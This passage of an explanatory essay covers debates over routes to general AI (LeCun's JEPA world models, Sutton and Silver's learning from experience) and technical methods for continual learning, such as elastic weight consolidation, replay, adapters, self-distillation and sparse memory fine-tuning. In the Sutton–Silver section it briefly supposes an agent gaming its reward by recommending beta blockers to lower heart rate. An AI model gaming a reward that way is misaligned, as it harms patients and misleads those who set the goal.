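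METR's estimate is also about progress on benchmarks, where researchers find out quickly whether a change has helped. Automated research will probably help less with long-term planning, where tests are slow. It could help more with continual learning, because many failed attempts would cause a model to lose abilities, which researchers could detect within hours. Even if this argument is right, new ideas may be necessary, as Hassabis says. The disagreement is only about how long they will take and who will have them.

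### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun gave the closing talk at the New Delhi symposium that Hassabis had opened. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for about twelve years before leaving in late 2025. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion, so he too has a financial stake in which view is right.

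LeCun's argument in Delhi began with an estimate, reported in Aktagon's unsigned summary *India AI Impact Summit 2026: Research Symposium on AI and Its Impact*, that all publicly available text comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as a child sees in its first four years. At eleven waking hours a day, four years is about 58 million seconds, so the child would have to take in 1.7 million bytes a second through the eyes, which is a plausible rate for the optic nerves. A four-year-old has read nothing but knows that a cup falls when pushed off a table. LeCun infers that most of what humans know about the world comes from watching it.

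The byte count is a weak measure of knowledge, because one second of video closely resembles the next, while a page of text may condense years of somebody's work. People born blind also grow up to understand the world well. LeCun's side can answer that repetition helps a learner find the regularities it needs. Still, the byte count alone doesn't show that text contains too little information, and developers can add images and video to the training data, as Google does with Gemini.

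LeCun has a better argument from performance. The next day he called language models "incredibly useful" but noted that AI systems pass the bar exam while no car can teach itself to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can (Gairola, 2026, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*). Driverless taxis exist, but their makers needed far more driving data and engineering than any teenager gets. Hassabis would call this contrast jaggedness, while LeCun thinks it comes from AI systems having learned about the world secondhand.

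At a conference near Delhi that week, LeCun said superintelligence would come, "But not through LLMs", which he ranked below a cat, ThePrint reports. Asked whether it would arrive soon, he said "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). At Brown University in April, he suggested that so many people disagree with him because systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

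### How a joint embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun thinks that feeding more video to existing models would not solve the problem, because of how those models predict. LeCun (2026), in the slides for the Brown lecture, writes that generative architectures "must predict every detail in the data". That is manageable for text, where a model can give a probability to each of perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, but a model can't do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 256^196,608 possible versions, and most of the differences between them, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, are unpredictable and unimportant.

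His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Take an image x, a later image y, and an action a in between, such as a robot arm pushing a cup. A generative model tries to produce y itself. A JEPA first passes each image through an encoder, a neural network f that turns it into a much shorter list of numbers, called a representation: s_x = f(x) and s_y = f(y). A second network g, the predictor, then estimates s_y from s_x and a. Training reduces the error

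‖g(s_x, a) − s_y‖².

The encoder learns along with the predictor, so it can drop whatever the predictor cannot predict. The representation omits the leaves but keeps the position of the cup.

This training can fail because f could turn every image into the same list of numbers, which would make the error zero without the system learning anything. Researchers call this collapse, and LeCun's slides list two main ways to prevent it. In distillation, the targets come from a second encoder that slowly follows the first as it changes. In information maximisation, the developer adds a term to the training objective that favours representations that differ between images and whose numbers don't duplicate each other.

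A trained JEPA can plan by encoding the present scene and a picture of the goal, then applying g repeatedly to predict where different sequences of actions would lead. It carries out the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, and a developer can rule out sequences that break a safety limit. In 世界科学's August feature *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026), LeCun says he can't imagine calling a system an intelligent agent if it can't foresee the consequences of its own actions.

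It is less clear whether nothing else will do. The same feature describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn taxi directions in New York. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when they asked for detours, which suggests that it had learned the usual sequences of turns without a usable map. That supports LeCun's diagnosis, though a model trained only on taxi routes is weak evidence about a frontier model in late 2026. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains in the feature that "world model" has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks. She says nobody knows what such a model has to contain, or whether having one would produce general intelligence.

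Generative models have also done better with video than LeCun's argument suggests. He writes in his slides that token-based generative models "simply do not work" with high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data. But World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a generative model, from the company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, that produces up to a minute of video, keeps the scene consistent in three dimensions and improves with more training compute. Atlas uses diffusion, which builds an image up from random noise and so never has to list the possibilities. Its results show that predicting the details is less hopeless than LeCun says, though they don't show that a robot could plan with the model.

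### What LeCun's approach has produced so far

AMI Labs has shown the public very little. Michael Rabbat, its vice president of world models, said in September that it was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). It has worked with partners to explore manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Tech Times judged that late-May preprints from LeCun's circle supported the JEPA training target but also found current models brittle.

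The most concrete results come from universities and other companies. LeCun and his co-workers built LeWorldModel, which learns its representation and the effects of actions together, directly from pixels. 智东西's *智澄AI联合清华、斯坦福发布世界模型，参数仅3910万* (2026) describes a descendant called JEPA Dots, built by the Chinese company 智澄AI with researchers at Tsinghua and Stanford, which controls a robot arm from camera images and conversational instructions.

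If a robot arm lifts a red cup, the result is the same whether the instruction was "pick up the red cup" or "pick up the blue cup". But mixing the instruction into the visual representation can make the predicted result change with the wording. JEPA Dots therefore keeps two representations. One is a list of 192 numbers that describes the scene without any language, and the model uses it to predict what an action will do. The other includes the instruction, and the model uses it only to choose an action.

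With about 39 million adjustable numbers, it completed 84.9% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. The article reports 82.8% for SmolVLA-240M, a larger model that builds on a language model, and 78.7% for NanoVLA-S. This is good performance for its size, but it leads SmolVLA-240M by only about two points. The researchers also tested it on the same forty tasks they had used in training, so the result is little evidence of the quick learning of new skills that LeCun promises.

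In November NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) described a world model by Ying Wang, LeCun and two colleagues that adjusts during planning when the lighting changes or an object turns out lighter than expected. This addresses continual learning on a small scale, in a system not trained on language. But a world model that can handle a cup is a long way from one that could plan a drug trial, a subject on which language models already contain a great deal of information. LeCun's side has yet to show how to get from one kind of world model to the other.

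### Sutton, Silver and learning from consequences

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for developing reinforcement learning, also rejects language models as a base. He wants machines to learn by acting, rather than mostly by watching as LeCun proposes, because only an agent that acts finds out whether it was right.

One of his own methods, temporal-difference learning, shows what he has in mind. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward it can expect from each situation s. It acts, receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects the estimate:

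V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. The number α sets the size of each correction, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. The agent can keep making these corrections for as long as it runs, without a teacher. In pretraining, by contrast, the correct answer is whatever somebody wrote. A model that repeats bad advice word for word gets a perfect score, because the score doesn't depend on whether the advice works.

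Amodei and Sutton appeal to the same principle. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton observed that general methods that exploit computing power keep beating methods with human knowledge built in. Amodei told Patel that his own hypothesis is basically the same. But Sutton counts the human writing that language models learn from as built-in human knowledge too, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake these models.

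His objection is weaker against the later stage of training. A model that writes a program and earns a reward when the tests pass has learned from a consequence. Paraphrasing Sutton, Patel put a stronger version to Amodei. He argued that developers spend billions on practice environments to teach models to use a spreadsheet or a web browser, which a system with the core of human learning would pick up by itself, so the spending suggests that the core is missing.

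Amodei agreed that it is puzzling that models need trillions of words when people don't, but guessed that it doesn't matter. A human brain starts with structure from evolution, while a language model starts from random numbers. He therefore places pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and a person's learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, the expensive training stands in for something like evolution, and developers only have to pay for it once. That is a reasonable answer about cost, but a less satisfying one about learning after training, because people continue to learn for decades, while a model loses what it learned in context when the context ends.

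In 2025, Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, developed the objection into a research programme. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argued that developers are running out of high-quality human data and that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They wanted agents with one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, so that an agent could pursue a goal for months or years. The agents would act through the same tools and sensors as people or machines. Their rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as a patient's resting heart rate or the strength of a new material, rather than a rater's opinion of an answer. The agents would also learn to predict the results of their actions and use those predictions to plan.

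The essay's main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program to check which were valid. In 2024 it helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This doesn't show that language models are the wrong base. AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with the learning method of AlphaZero, so it seems closer to Hassabis's roadmap than to an alternative.

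In mathematics, answers can also be checked perfectly, but in most of life the reward is late, noisy or easy to game. An agent rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate might learn to recommend beta blockers. Silver and Sutton proposed that users adjust the reward as they see the results, which would help but would make the agent depend on human opinion again. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on the idea that machines should learn from their own experience.

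### Where the three views part

Much of this dispute is about four questions that experiments can address, and the people involved divide differently on each.

Amodei thinks that a long context, on top of broad training, may be enough for lasting learning without changing a model's weights. Hassabis wants something like the brain's consolidation of memories during sleep. Sutton thinks an agent that stops updating itself has stopped learning in the sense he cares about. If a system with fixed weights became as good at a job over six months as a new employee does, that would be strong evidence for Amodei's view.

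If broader training generalises as Amodei expects, odd failures on easy problems should become rarer as models scale, without special effort. Hassabis is unsure whether they will. He calls consistency a major problem but doesn't say that it needs a breakthrough. LeCun would expect new failures to appear elsewhere as developers patch the old ones, because he thinks the models lack the underlying understanding.

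The forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on whether present training keeps extending the length of projects AI can plan, since an AI that replaces a research team has to carry projects through for months. Hassabis thinks long-term planning may need a new idea. Silver and Sutton think it needs training on long streams of experience, which today's developers mostly don't provide. Continued growth from hours to weeks would support the forecasters, but if growth levels off when tasks can't be checked quickly, that would support their critics.

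Hassabis and LeCun both want explicit search, in which a system uses a model of the world to compare possible courses of action before it takes one, although only Hassabis would get much of that model from language. Amodei's list of ingredients does not include search as a separate item. If reinforcement learning can teach a model to weigh alternatives in its own chain of reasoning, a separate planner may add little.

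## Continual learning by changing a model's weights

The most direct way to keep a model learning is to keep training it. Developers adjust a model's weights for months before release, and they could technically continue afterwards. But a network that trains on something new tends to lose some of its earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) described the lack of methods for continual learning as "a key barrier to the development of artificial general intelligence". Hassabis was one of its fourteen authors, so he had identified this problem about ten years before he spoke in New Delhi.

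### Why companies freeze a released model

Forgetting is the main obstacle, but companies would have reasons to freeze their models even without it. One is that learning takes more computation and memory than answering. A network reads or writes a token with one forward calculation. To learn from the token, it also needs a backward calculation of how each weight should change, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. The chips also have to store extra numbers for every weight that might change.

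Another reason is that a company serves many users with one set of weights. Its chips process many people's requests together, which keeps the price low. If the weights changed separately with each user's conversations, each user would need their own copy. A model with seven billion weights, small by current standards, takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes a weight, so a million copies would take up 14 petabytes. The company could instead train one shared model on everyone's conversations, but then one user's mistakes or private details could reach all the others. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language models safely in products, notes that people have extracted memorised text from such models.

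Updates also make the tests that the company ran before release less useful. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) ranks this as the main drawback of learning during use, above chip time, because benchmark reports and security reviews all refer to one particular set of weights.

### How new training overwrites old knowledge

In an ordinary network, each weight takes part in the calculations for a huge range of inputs. When a developer trains the network on a new task, each step changes each weight θ according to the rule

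θ ← θ − η × (slope of the new task's loss at θ),

where the loss is the penalty for wrong answers and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The old task does not appear in this rule. If moving a weight helps with the new task, it moves, whatever that does to the old one.

Suppose a weight θ starts at 0, which minimizes the old task's loss, 2θ², and the new task's loss is (θ − 3)². The slope of the new loss at 0 is −6, so with a learning rate of η = 0.1, the first step moves the weight to 0.6. The second moves it to 1.08, where the old task's loss is about 2.3, up from 0. If training continues, the weight settles at 3, where the new loss is 0 and the old loss is 18.

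If the developer had trained on both tasks together, training would have minimised the sum of the two losses and the weight would have settled at 1. Pretraining avoids the trouble for the same reason, because developers shuffle their data so that each step draws on many subjects and the weights have to suit all of them. After release, experience arrives in order, for example as a week of one customer's invoices followed by a week of another's contracts.

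Forgetting is not as inevitable as the example suggests, because the example has only one weight, which can't suit both tasks. A large network has so many weights that many different settings perform equally well on the old task, and one of them will probably also suit the new task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues built their method on this observation. Ordinary training on the new task doesn't favor a setting that suits both tasks over one that suits only the new task.

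In October 2026, *A Deafening Silence* traced much of the forgetting in language models to a more specific cause, the absence of some tokens from the new training data. To predict the next token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary, using a list of numbers for each token called its output embedding, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Each training step raises the score of the token that really came next and lowers the others a little, so the score of a token that never appears in the new data only goes down. A model that trains for a while on English contracts could therefore lose some of its Korean.

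Each push on an absent token is tiny, but Adam, the standard training algorithm, magnifies it. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its slopes, so that weights with small slopes also move. For a steady slope g, the step is about η × g/(|g| + ε), where ε is a very small constant. If g is 10⁻⁶ and ε is 10⁻⁸, the fraction is about 0.99, and the weight moves almost as fast as one with a large slope. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ would cut the fraction to about 0.01.

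The proposed remedy is to raise ε for the output embeddings alone. In tests on models with between 160 million and 12 billion weights, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, and the models still learned the new material. Correcting the embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5%. The fix is unusually easy to apply, but it can only help where the new data leaves out much of the vocabulary, and even there much of the forgetting remained.

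### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues took their idea from the brain. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow stronger and stay that way while it learns other things, and the mouse loses the skill if experimenters erase them. Elastic weight consolidation imitates this by making the weights that matter most to an old task harder to move. The developer trains on the new task with an added penalty:

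L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F(θ − θ_old)².

L_new is the new task's loss, θ_old is the value each weight had after the old task, and the sum runs over all the weights. F is the importance of a weight to the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts overall. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

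The formula comes from probability theory. Given the old task's data, some settings of the weights are more probable than others. The exact distribution is too complicated to compute, so the method approximates it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value. The more a small change to a weight would have spoiled the old answers, the narrower its curve. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, which gives the squared term in the penalty. F, known as the Fisher information, measures how narrow the curve is, and a developer can calculate it from the slopes that training already uses.

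For example, suppose two weights both start at 0, each has a new-task loss of (θ − 3)², and λ = 1. The weight that matters to the old task has F = 4, so training minimises (θ − 3)² + 2θ². The slope is 2(θ − 3) + 4θ, which is zero at θ = 1, so the weight stops there. The other weight has F = 0 and therefore no penalty, so it moves to 3. The important weight ends up exactly where joint training on both tasks would have put it, without using any of the old data.

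A uniform penalty does worse on both tasks. If both weights had F = 2, both would stop at 1.5. The new task's total loss would be 4.5, compared with 4 under the weighted penalty, and the old task's loss would be 4.5 instead of 2.

The first experiments used images of handwritten digits. For each new task, the researchers scrambled the pixels of every image in one fixed way, so the network had to learn to read the digits again. With ordinary training, the network soon performed badly on the earlier versions. Applying the same penalty to changes in every weight preserved its performance on those versions but prevented it from learning new ones. Earlier methods had worked for at most two scrambled versions, but with elastic weight consolidation the network learned a longer series and its errors grew only modestly.

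The team then trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. An agent could earn at most one point per game, which it got for playing at human level. With ordinary training, the total stayed below one because an agent never knew more than one game at a time, while agents trained with the penalty learned several. These agents also had other aids, including a module that recognised which game was being played, a store of recent play for each game, and a small number of weights reserved for each.

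Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the result in a paper that reuses the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed on scrambled and rotated digits that the penalty greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning. But the method is poorly suited to a large language model. The developer has to store an old value and an importance for every weight, which triples the numbers to keep. The "old task" is also everything the model can do, so the developer has to choose a sample of data that represents all of it before calculating F. The penalties also accumulate, so a network that has learned many tasks has fewer weights free to change.

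### Replaying old data and adding small adapters

Replay is simpler. The developer keeps examples from earlier training and mixes them into the new data, which restores some of the shuffling that protects against forgetting during pretraining. Replay works well and is popular, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues pointed out that the store of old data has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

Training time can grow faster still. If each new task takes one day and the developer also spends a day on each earlier task, the hundredth task takes a hundred days and the whole series takes 5,050. Rehearsing each old task for only a tenth of a day cuts the total to 595 days, still about six times as long as training without replay. A company that adapts another developer's model may not have the original data at all. According to *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer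 and colleagues, 2025), even the original developer has difficulty mixing the old data, because modern models go through several rounds of training and each round has taught something worth keeping.

Low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA, leave the original weights unchanged. Much of a network consists of square tables of weights. For a table W with 4,096 rows and columns, the developer adds the product of two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so that the network uses W + BA. Training changes only A and B, which together have 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the nearly 16.8 million in W.

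Adapters make personal copies practical because a company can keep one base model on its chips and load a small adapter for each customer. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. But a small adapter can hold only a limited amount of new knowledge, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which LoRA forgot less than full training but also learned less. If each task has its own adapter, the system has to choose which one to load, and a lesson in one adapter doesn't help the others. Continuing to train a single adapter avoids this, but each new lesson overwrites earlier ones inside the adapter and changes how the whole model behaves.

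### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

These methods all add some protection to ordinary training. Recent work has found that the choice of training method itself also makes a large difference. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on answers somebody else has written, while in on-policy reinforcement learning it trains on answers it has produced itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two on a language model with three billion weights, trained on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model with seven billion weights to pick up a can.

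They ran dozens of versions with different settings and tested the language models on six older benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the models improved at the new task and lost almost nothing on the old ones. With supervised fine-tuning, they could become just as good at the new task, but only by losing old abilities, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss.

The explanation depends on how far retraining shifts the probabilities of the model's answers, which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures. If the original model gives an answer probability p₀ and the retrained model gives it p, the divergence is the sum of p₀ × log(p₀/p) over all possible answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence on the new task alone predicts how much the model will forget about everything else.

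They studied this in a small network that had to show whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, where any even digit was a correct answer for an even image. For example, the original network might answer "2" with probability 60%, "4" with 20%, and some odd digit with 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so it might end at 74% for "2", 25% for "4" and 1% for odd digits, a divergence of 0.43. If a supervised data set labels every even image "4", the network might end at 98% for "4", 1% for "2" and 1% for odd digits. It is right just as often, but the divergence is 2.7. Supervised training has nearly eliminated a correct answer, and the changes this requires spread to other abilities.

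A simple curve based on KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. When the researchers used supervised training with the correct labels closest to the original network's answers, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning preserves knowledge by staying close to the original model, which supervised training can also do. Reinforcement learning tends to stay close because a model can only be rewarded for answers it already gives some of the time.

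Another group had attributed the advantage to learning from failed attempts, which supervised training lacks. Shenfeld and colleagues tested on-policy methods with and without learning from failures, and in both cases the models kept their old abilities better than models trained on fixed data.

The finding is encouraging for Hassabis's roadmap, which relies on more reinforcement learning. But each experiment added only one new task. A model that changes a little with each task may still end up far from where it began after a hundred of them. Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, and most of what an employee learns in a week isn't scored.

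### Models that produce their own lessons

Self-distillation is meant to give the same benefit without a reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a question and an expert's worked answer, while the student is given only the question. The student generates its own answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. Because the teacher is the same model with more information, its probabilities usually favour text close to what the student might have generated anyway.

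On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% when shown an expert example. Measured by KL divergence, the teacher's answers were about half as far from the original model's as those of a model fine-tuned directly on the examples. In effect, the method turns in-context learning into a lasting change in the weights.

The main experiment trained a model with seven billion weights on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. The model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones when trained with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning it began to lose each skill as soon as training moved on to the next.

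The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. It then answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. The gap was larger for questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, where the scores were 98% and 80%. A model with unchanged weights scored slightly higher on both sets of questions, at 91% and 100%, when the researchers gave it the right article for each question. For facts that a system can look up, changing the weights has so far only roughly matched giving the model the text. The case for changing the weights is stronger for skills and for knowledge that isn't conveniently written down.

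Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns from examples in its context, so it works better in larger models. On the science questions, it scored lower than supervised fine-tuning in a model with three billion weights, but four points higher with seven billion and seven points higher with fourteen billion. If that trend continues, frontier models should benefit more than any model in the experiment. The method needed about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long, and the model still lost some older abilities. The student also picked up odd habits, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

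A later paper, *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), is more guarded. It says these methods "have claimed" nearly seamless continual learning, and it links failures of related methods to "forking suppression", which apparently means that a model loses points where its reasoning could have branched. Shenfeld and colleagues had earlier looked for a similar problem by letting their model try each question up to 128 times. It still found more correct answers than the original model, which suggests that training had not simply narrowed its options, at least on those tasks.

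SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs) gives the model more control over its training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it, called a self-edit. Training on the list updates a small adapter, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning favours the self-edits that lead to the best answers, so the model gradually learns to write more useful ones.

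Rewriting a passage as notes helps a great deal. A model with seven billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions before any training and only 33.5% after training on the passage itself. With its own notes, it reached 39.7% before reinforcement learning and 47.0% afterwards. With notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, it reached 46.3%. It scored 43.8% when it learned 200 passages at once.

In a second test, a model with one billion weights chose how to adjust itself to visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. It succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because they knew the model could solve them with the right adjustments.

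SEAL does nothing to prevent forgetting. When the researchers updated the model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though its performance never collapsed. Training is also slow because the model must be fine-tuned and tested separately for each self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Each of the two rounds of reinforcement learning used 50 passages with five self-edits per passage, making 500 trials in total, or four to six hours if run one at a time.

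A model that redesigns its own learning is still some way off. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up using a model with eight billion weights, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but that both it and the original project let the model choose only its training data and a few settings.

### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues at Meta address forgetting more directly. If new knowledge damages old knowledge because they share weights, each new fact should change as few weights as possible. They replaced one of a model's middle layers with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the model looks up a few dozen slots and combines their contents, so most of the memory goes unused in any particular sentence.

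Restricting training to the slots that a new fact uses was not enough, because some of those slots also help with grammar or other general matters. The team therefore ranked slots with a formula from document search:

score = (slot's share of the lookups for the new fact) × log[(N + 1)/(n + 1)].

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. With N = 1,000, a slot that accounts for 5% of the lookups and is used by only one of those batches scores 0.31. If every batch used it, it would score zero and training wouldn't change it. In the main test, each step changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots, or about half a million numbers.

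Researchers taught 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, using 64 paraphrases of each fact. Then they tested it on questions about other things. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after training with LoRA, and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. With sparse memory fine-tuning, the model also learned the new facts at least as well as with the other two methods. A second test, with 1,824 Wikipedia paragraphs, gave the same ranking.

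The LoRA figure suggests that a small adapter does not protect enough against forgetting. Even 11% is a substantial loss after a thousand facts, which an office worker might encounter in a few weeks. The researchers also found that Adam made forgetting worse in the memory layer and that a simpler algorithm gave better results. This fits the account of absent tokens in *A Deafening Silence*, except that the simpler algorithm did not help full fine-tuning or LoRA in the same way.

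The model in this experiment had its memory layer from the start of pretraining. If the method required this, it could not be used on existing models. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that other developers have already trained. It again reports little forgetting, while full fine-tuning made the models much worse at solving school mathematics problems. How well the method balanced learning against forgetting depended on the task and on how it scored the slots.

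*Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the reasoning to long-term use, during which interference can keep building up if each update changes the whole network. The paper proposes finding parts of the network that later tasks can reuse, and directing updates there.

### Models that change as they read

In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google propose building continual learning into the network's design. They compare today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their distant past and the present moment but can't form new lasting memories. They describe a transformer's parts as updating at two extreme rates. Attention, which looks back over the context, responds to every new token, while the weights that hold long-term knowledge never change after training.

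Their model, Hope, covers the range between these extremes by passing information through a chain of blocks that update at different rates as the model reads. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, and slow blocks, which change little, may still hold information that the fast ones have lost. Another part of Hope learns how to adjust its own updates.

In the experiment closest to Hassabis's complaint, models had to learn Manchu and Kalamang in sequence and then translate both into English. Kalamang is a language of Indonesian New Guinea with very few speakers. A model using ordinary in-context learning did reasonably well when it learned each language separately, but lost nearly all of the benefit when it learned one after the other. Hope, with three extra levels of memory, almost matched the results from learning the languages separately. The researchers also converted Llama models with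 three and eight billion weights by training them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models learned to sort text into as many as 150 categories, introduced in stages, and did better than elastic weight consolidation.

Hope also did well as an ordinary language model. With 1.3 billion weights, it averaged 58.0% on tests of language and common sense, compared with 53.4% for a transformer of the same size. The transformer was much better at finding exact details in a text, scoring 67.3% on one such test compared with Hope's 41.9%.

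Learning two languages is a small test, and Behrouz and colleagues write that forgetting "is not 'solved' in general". They regard forgetting as a natural result of compression, since a network of limited size has to lose some information to make room for more. This is close to Hassabis's suggestion that AI systems may lack a good way to forget. But the work imitates only the consolidation that happens soon after learning. It leaves out the replay of memories during sleep, the part of the brain's method that Hassabis mentions most often.

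*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) keeps the transformer almost unchanged but continues training it as it reads. The model can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens and relies on its weights for everything earlier. After each block of about 1,000 tokens, it takes one training step based on how well it predicted that block, so a text of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates. These updates compress the gist of the text into the weights.

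Ordinary pretraining prepares a model poorly for updating its weights as it reads, because it rewards good predictions from the weights the model already has. The researchers therefore had the model practice these updates on each text during pretraining. The training algorithm then adjusted the starting weights to improve the model's predictions after the updates. To limit forgetting, only the last quarter of the network's blocks change during reading, and each of those blocks has a second, fixed store for knowledge from pretraining.

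With three billion weights, the model predicted long texts slightly better than a transformer that could look back over the whole text, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. But it kept very little exact detail. When the researchers hid a number in a text of that length, the model found it 5% of the time, compared with 86% for the full transformer. This limits its use as an assistant, which needs to recall details such as account numbers.

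The updates last for only one document, and the model starts the next one from its original weights. The method therefore handles a long context with less compute but doesn't let the model learn a job, although it might do both if somebody found a safe way to keep the changes.

### From small experiments to released products

The table shows the largest model in each set of experiments and how much the model had to learn in sequence.

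| Method | Largest model | Learned in sequence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | small networks for digits and games | scrambled digit tasks; sets of ten Atari games | Kirkpatrick and colleagues |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 3 billion weights (language), 7 billion (robot) | one new task at a time | Shenfeld and colleagues |
| Self-distillation | 7 billion in sequence, 14 billion on one task | three skills | Shenfeld and colleagues |
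| SEAL | 7 billion | a series of short passages | Zweiger and colleagues |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts, or 1,824 paragraphs | Lin and colleagues |
| Hope | 8 billion | two languages, or up to 150 categories | Behrouz and colleagues |
| End-to-end test-time training | 3 billion | one text of up to 128,000 tokens | Tandon and colleagues |

These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the sequences are short. The two longest, both from the work on sparse memory, consist of Wikipedia paragraphs and trivia facts, and learning facts is easier than getting better at a job. None of the experiments has a model learn for months, building later skills on earlier ones without being told where one task ends and the next begins. The short sequences may be a bigger concern than the small models, because small losses at each step can add up, while self-distillation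 improved as models grew.

AI laboratories may have made more progress than they have published. In his keynote on 19 February, the day after his session with Ravindran, Hassabis said that Google's research office in Bangalore works on continual learning, among other subjects, for its products, according to the transcript from dig.watch. But no major laboratory appears to have announced a frontier model whose weights keep changing as people use it. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, published in November, described how ChatGPT remembers details about its users and Claude Code takes notes on their preferences. Both products store this information as text and don't change the model's weights.

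Start-ups are making larger promises. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* advertises AI systems that belong to one company and "keep learning from real work", and announces $110 million in funding. Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, who wrote its statement of purpose, also co-authored the work on end-to-end test-time training, so the company has relevant expertise. Its site gives no results and describes improving skills and tools as well as models, so customers can't tell how much of the learning would happen in the weights. Selling each business a separate system does at least avoid the problem of serving millions of people with one changing model.

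*RADE* recommends a compromise that draws on the theory of complementary learning systems, which Hassabis helped to update in 2016. The theory holds that one system in the brain records events quickly and another slowly works them into general knowledge. In the same way, a deployed model would adapt quickly outside its weights. The company would change the weights only to incorporate patterns that proved stable, and would run regression tests to check that nothing that used to work had broken. Companies already do something similar when they train a new version every few months and withdraw the old one. The new version can draw on what the company learned from the last, but users who spent those months teaching the old model have no assurance that anything they taught it will carry over.

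## Continual learning with fixed weights: context and external memory

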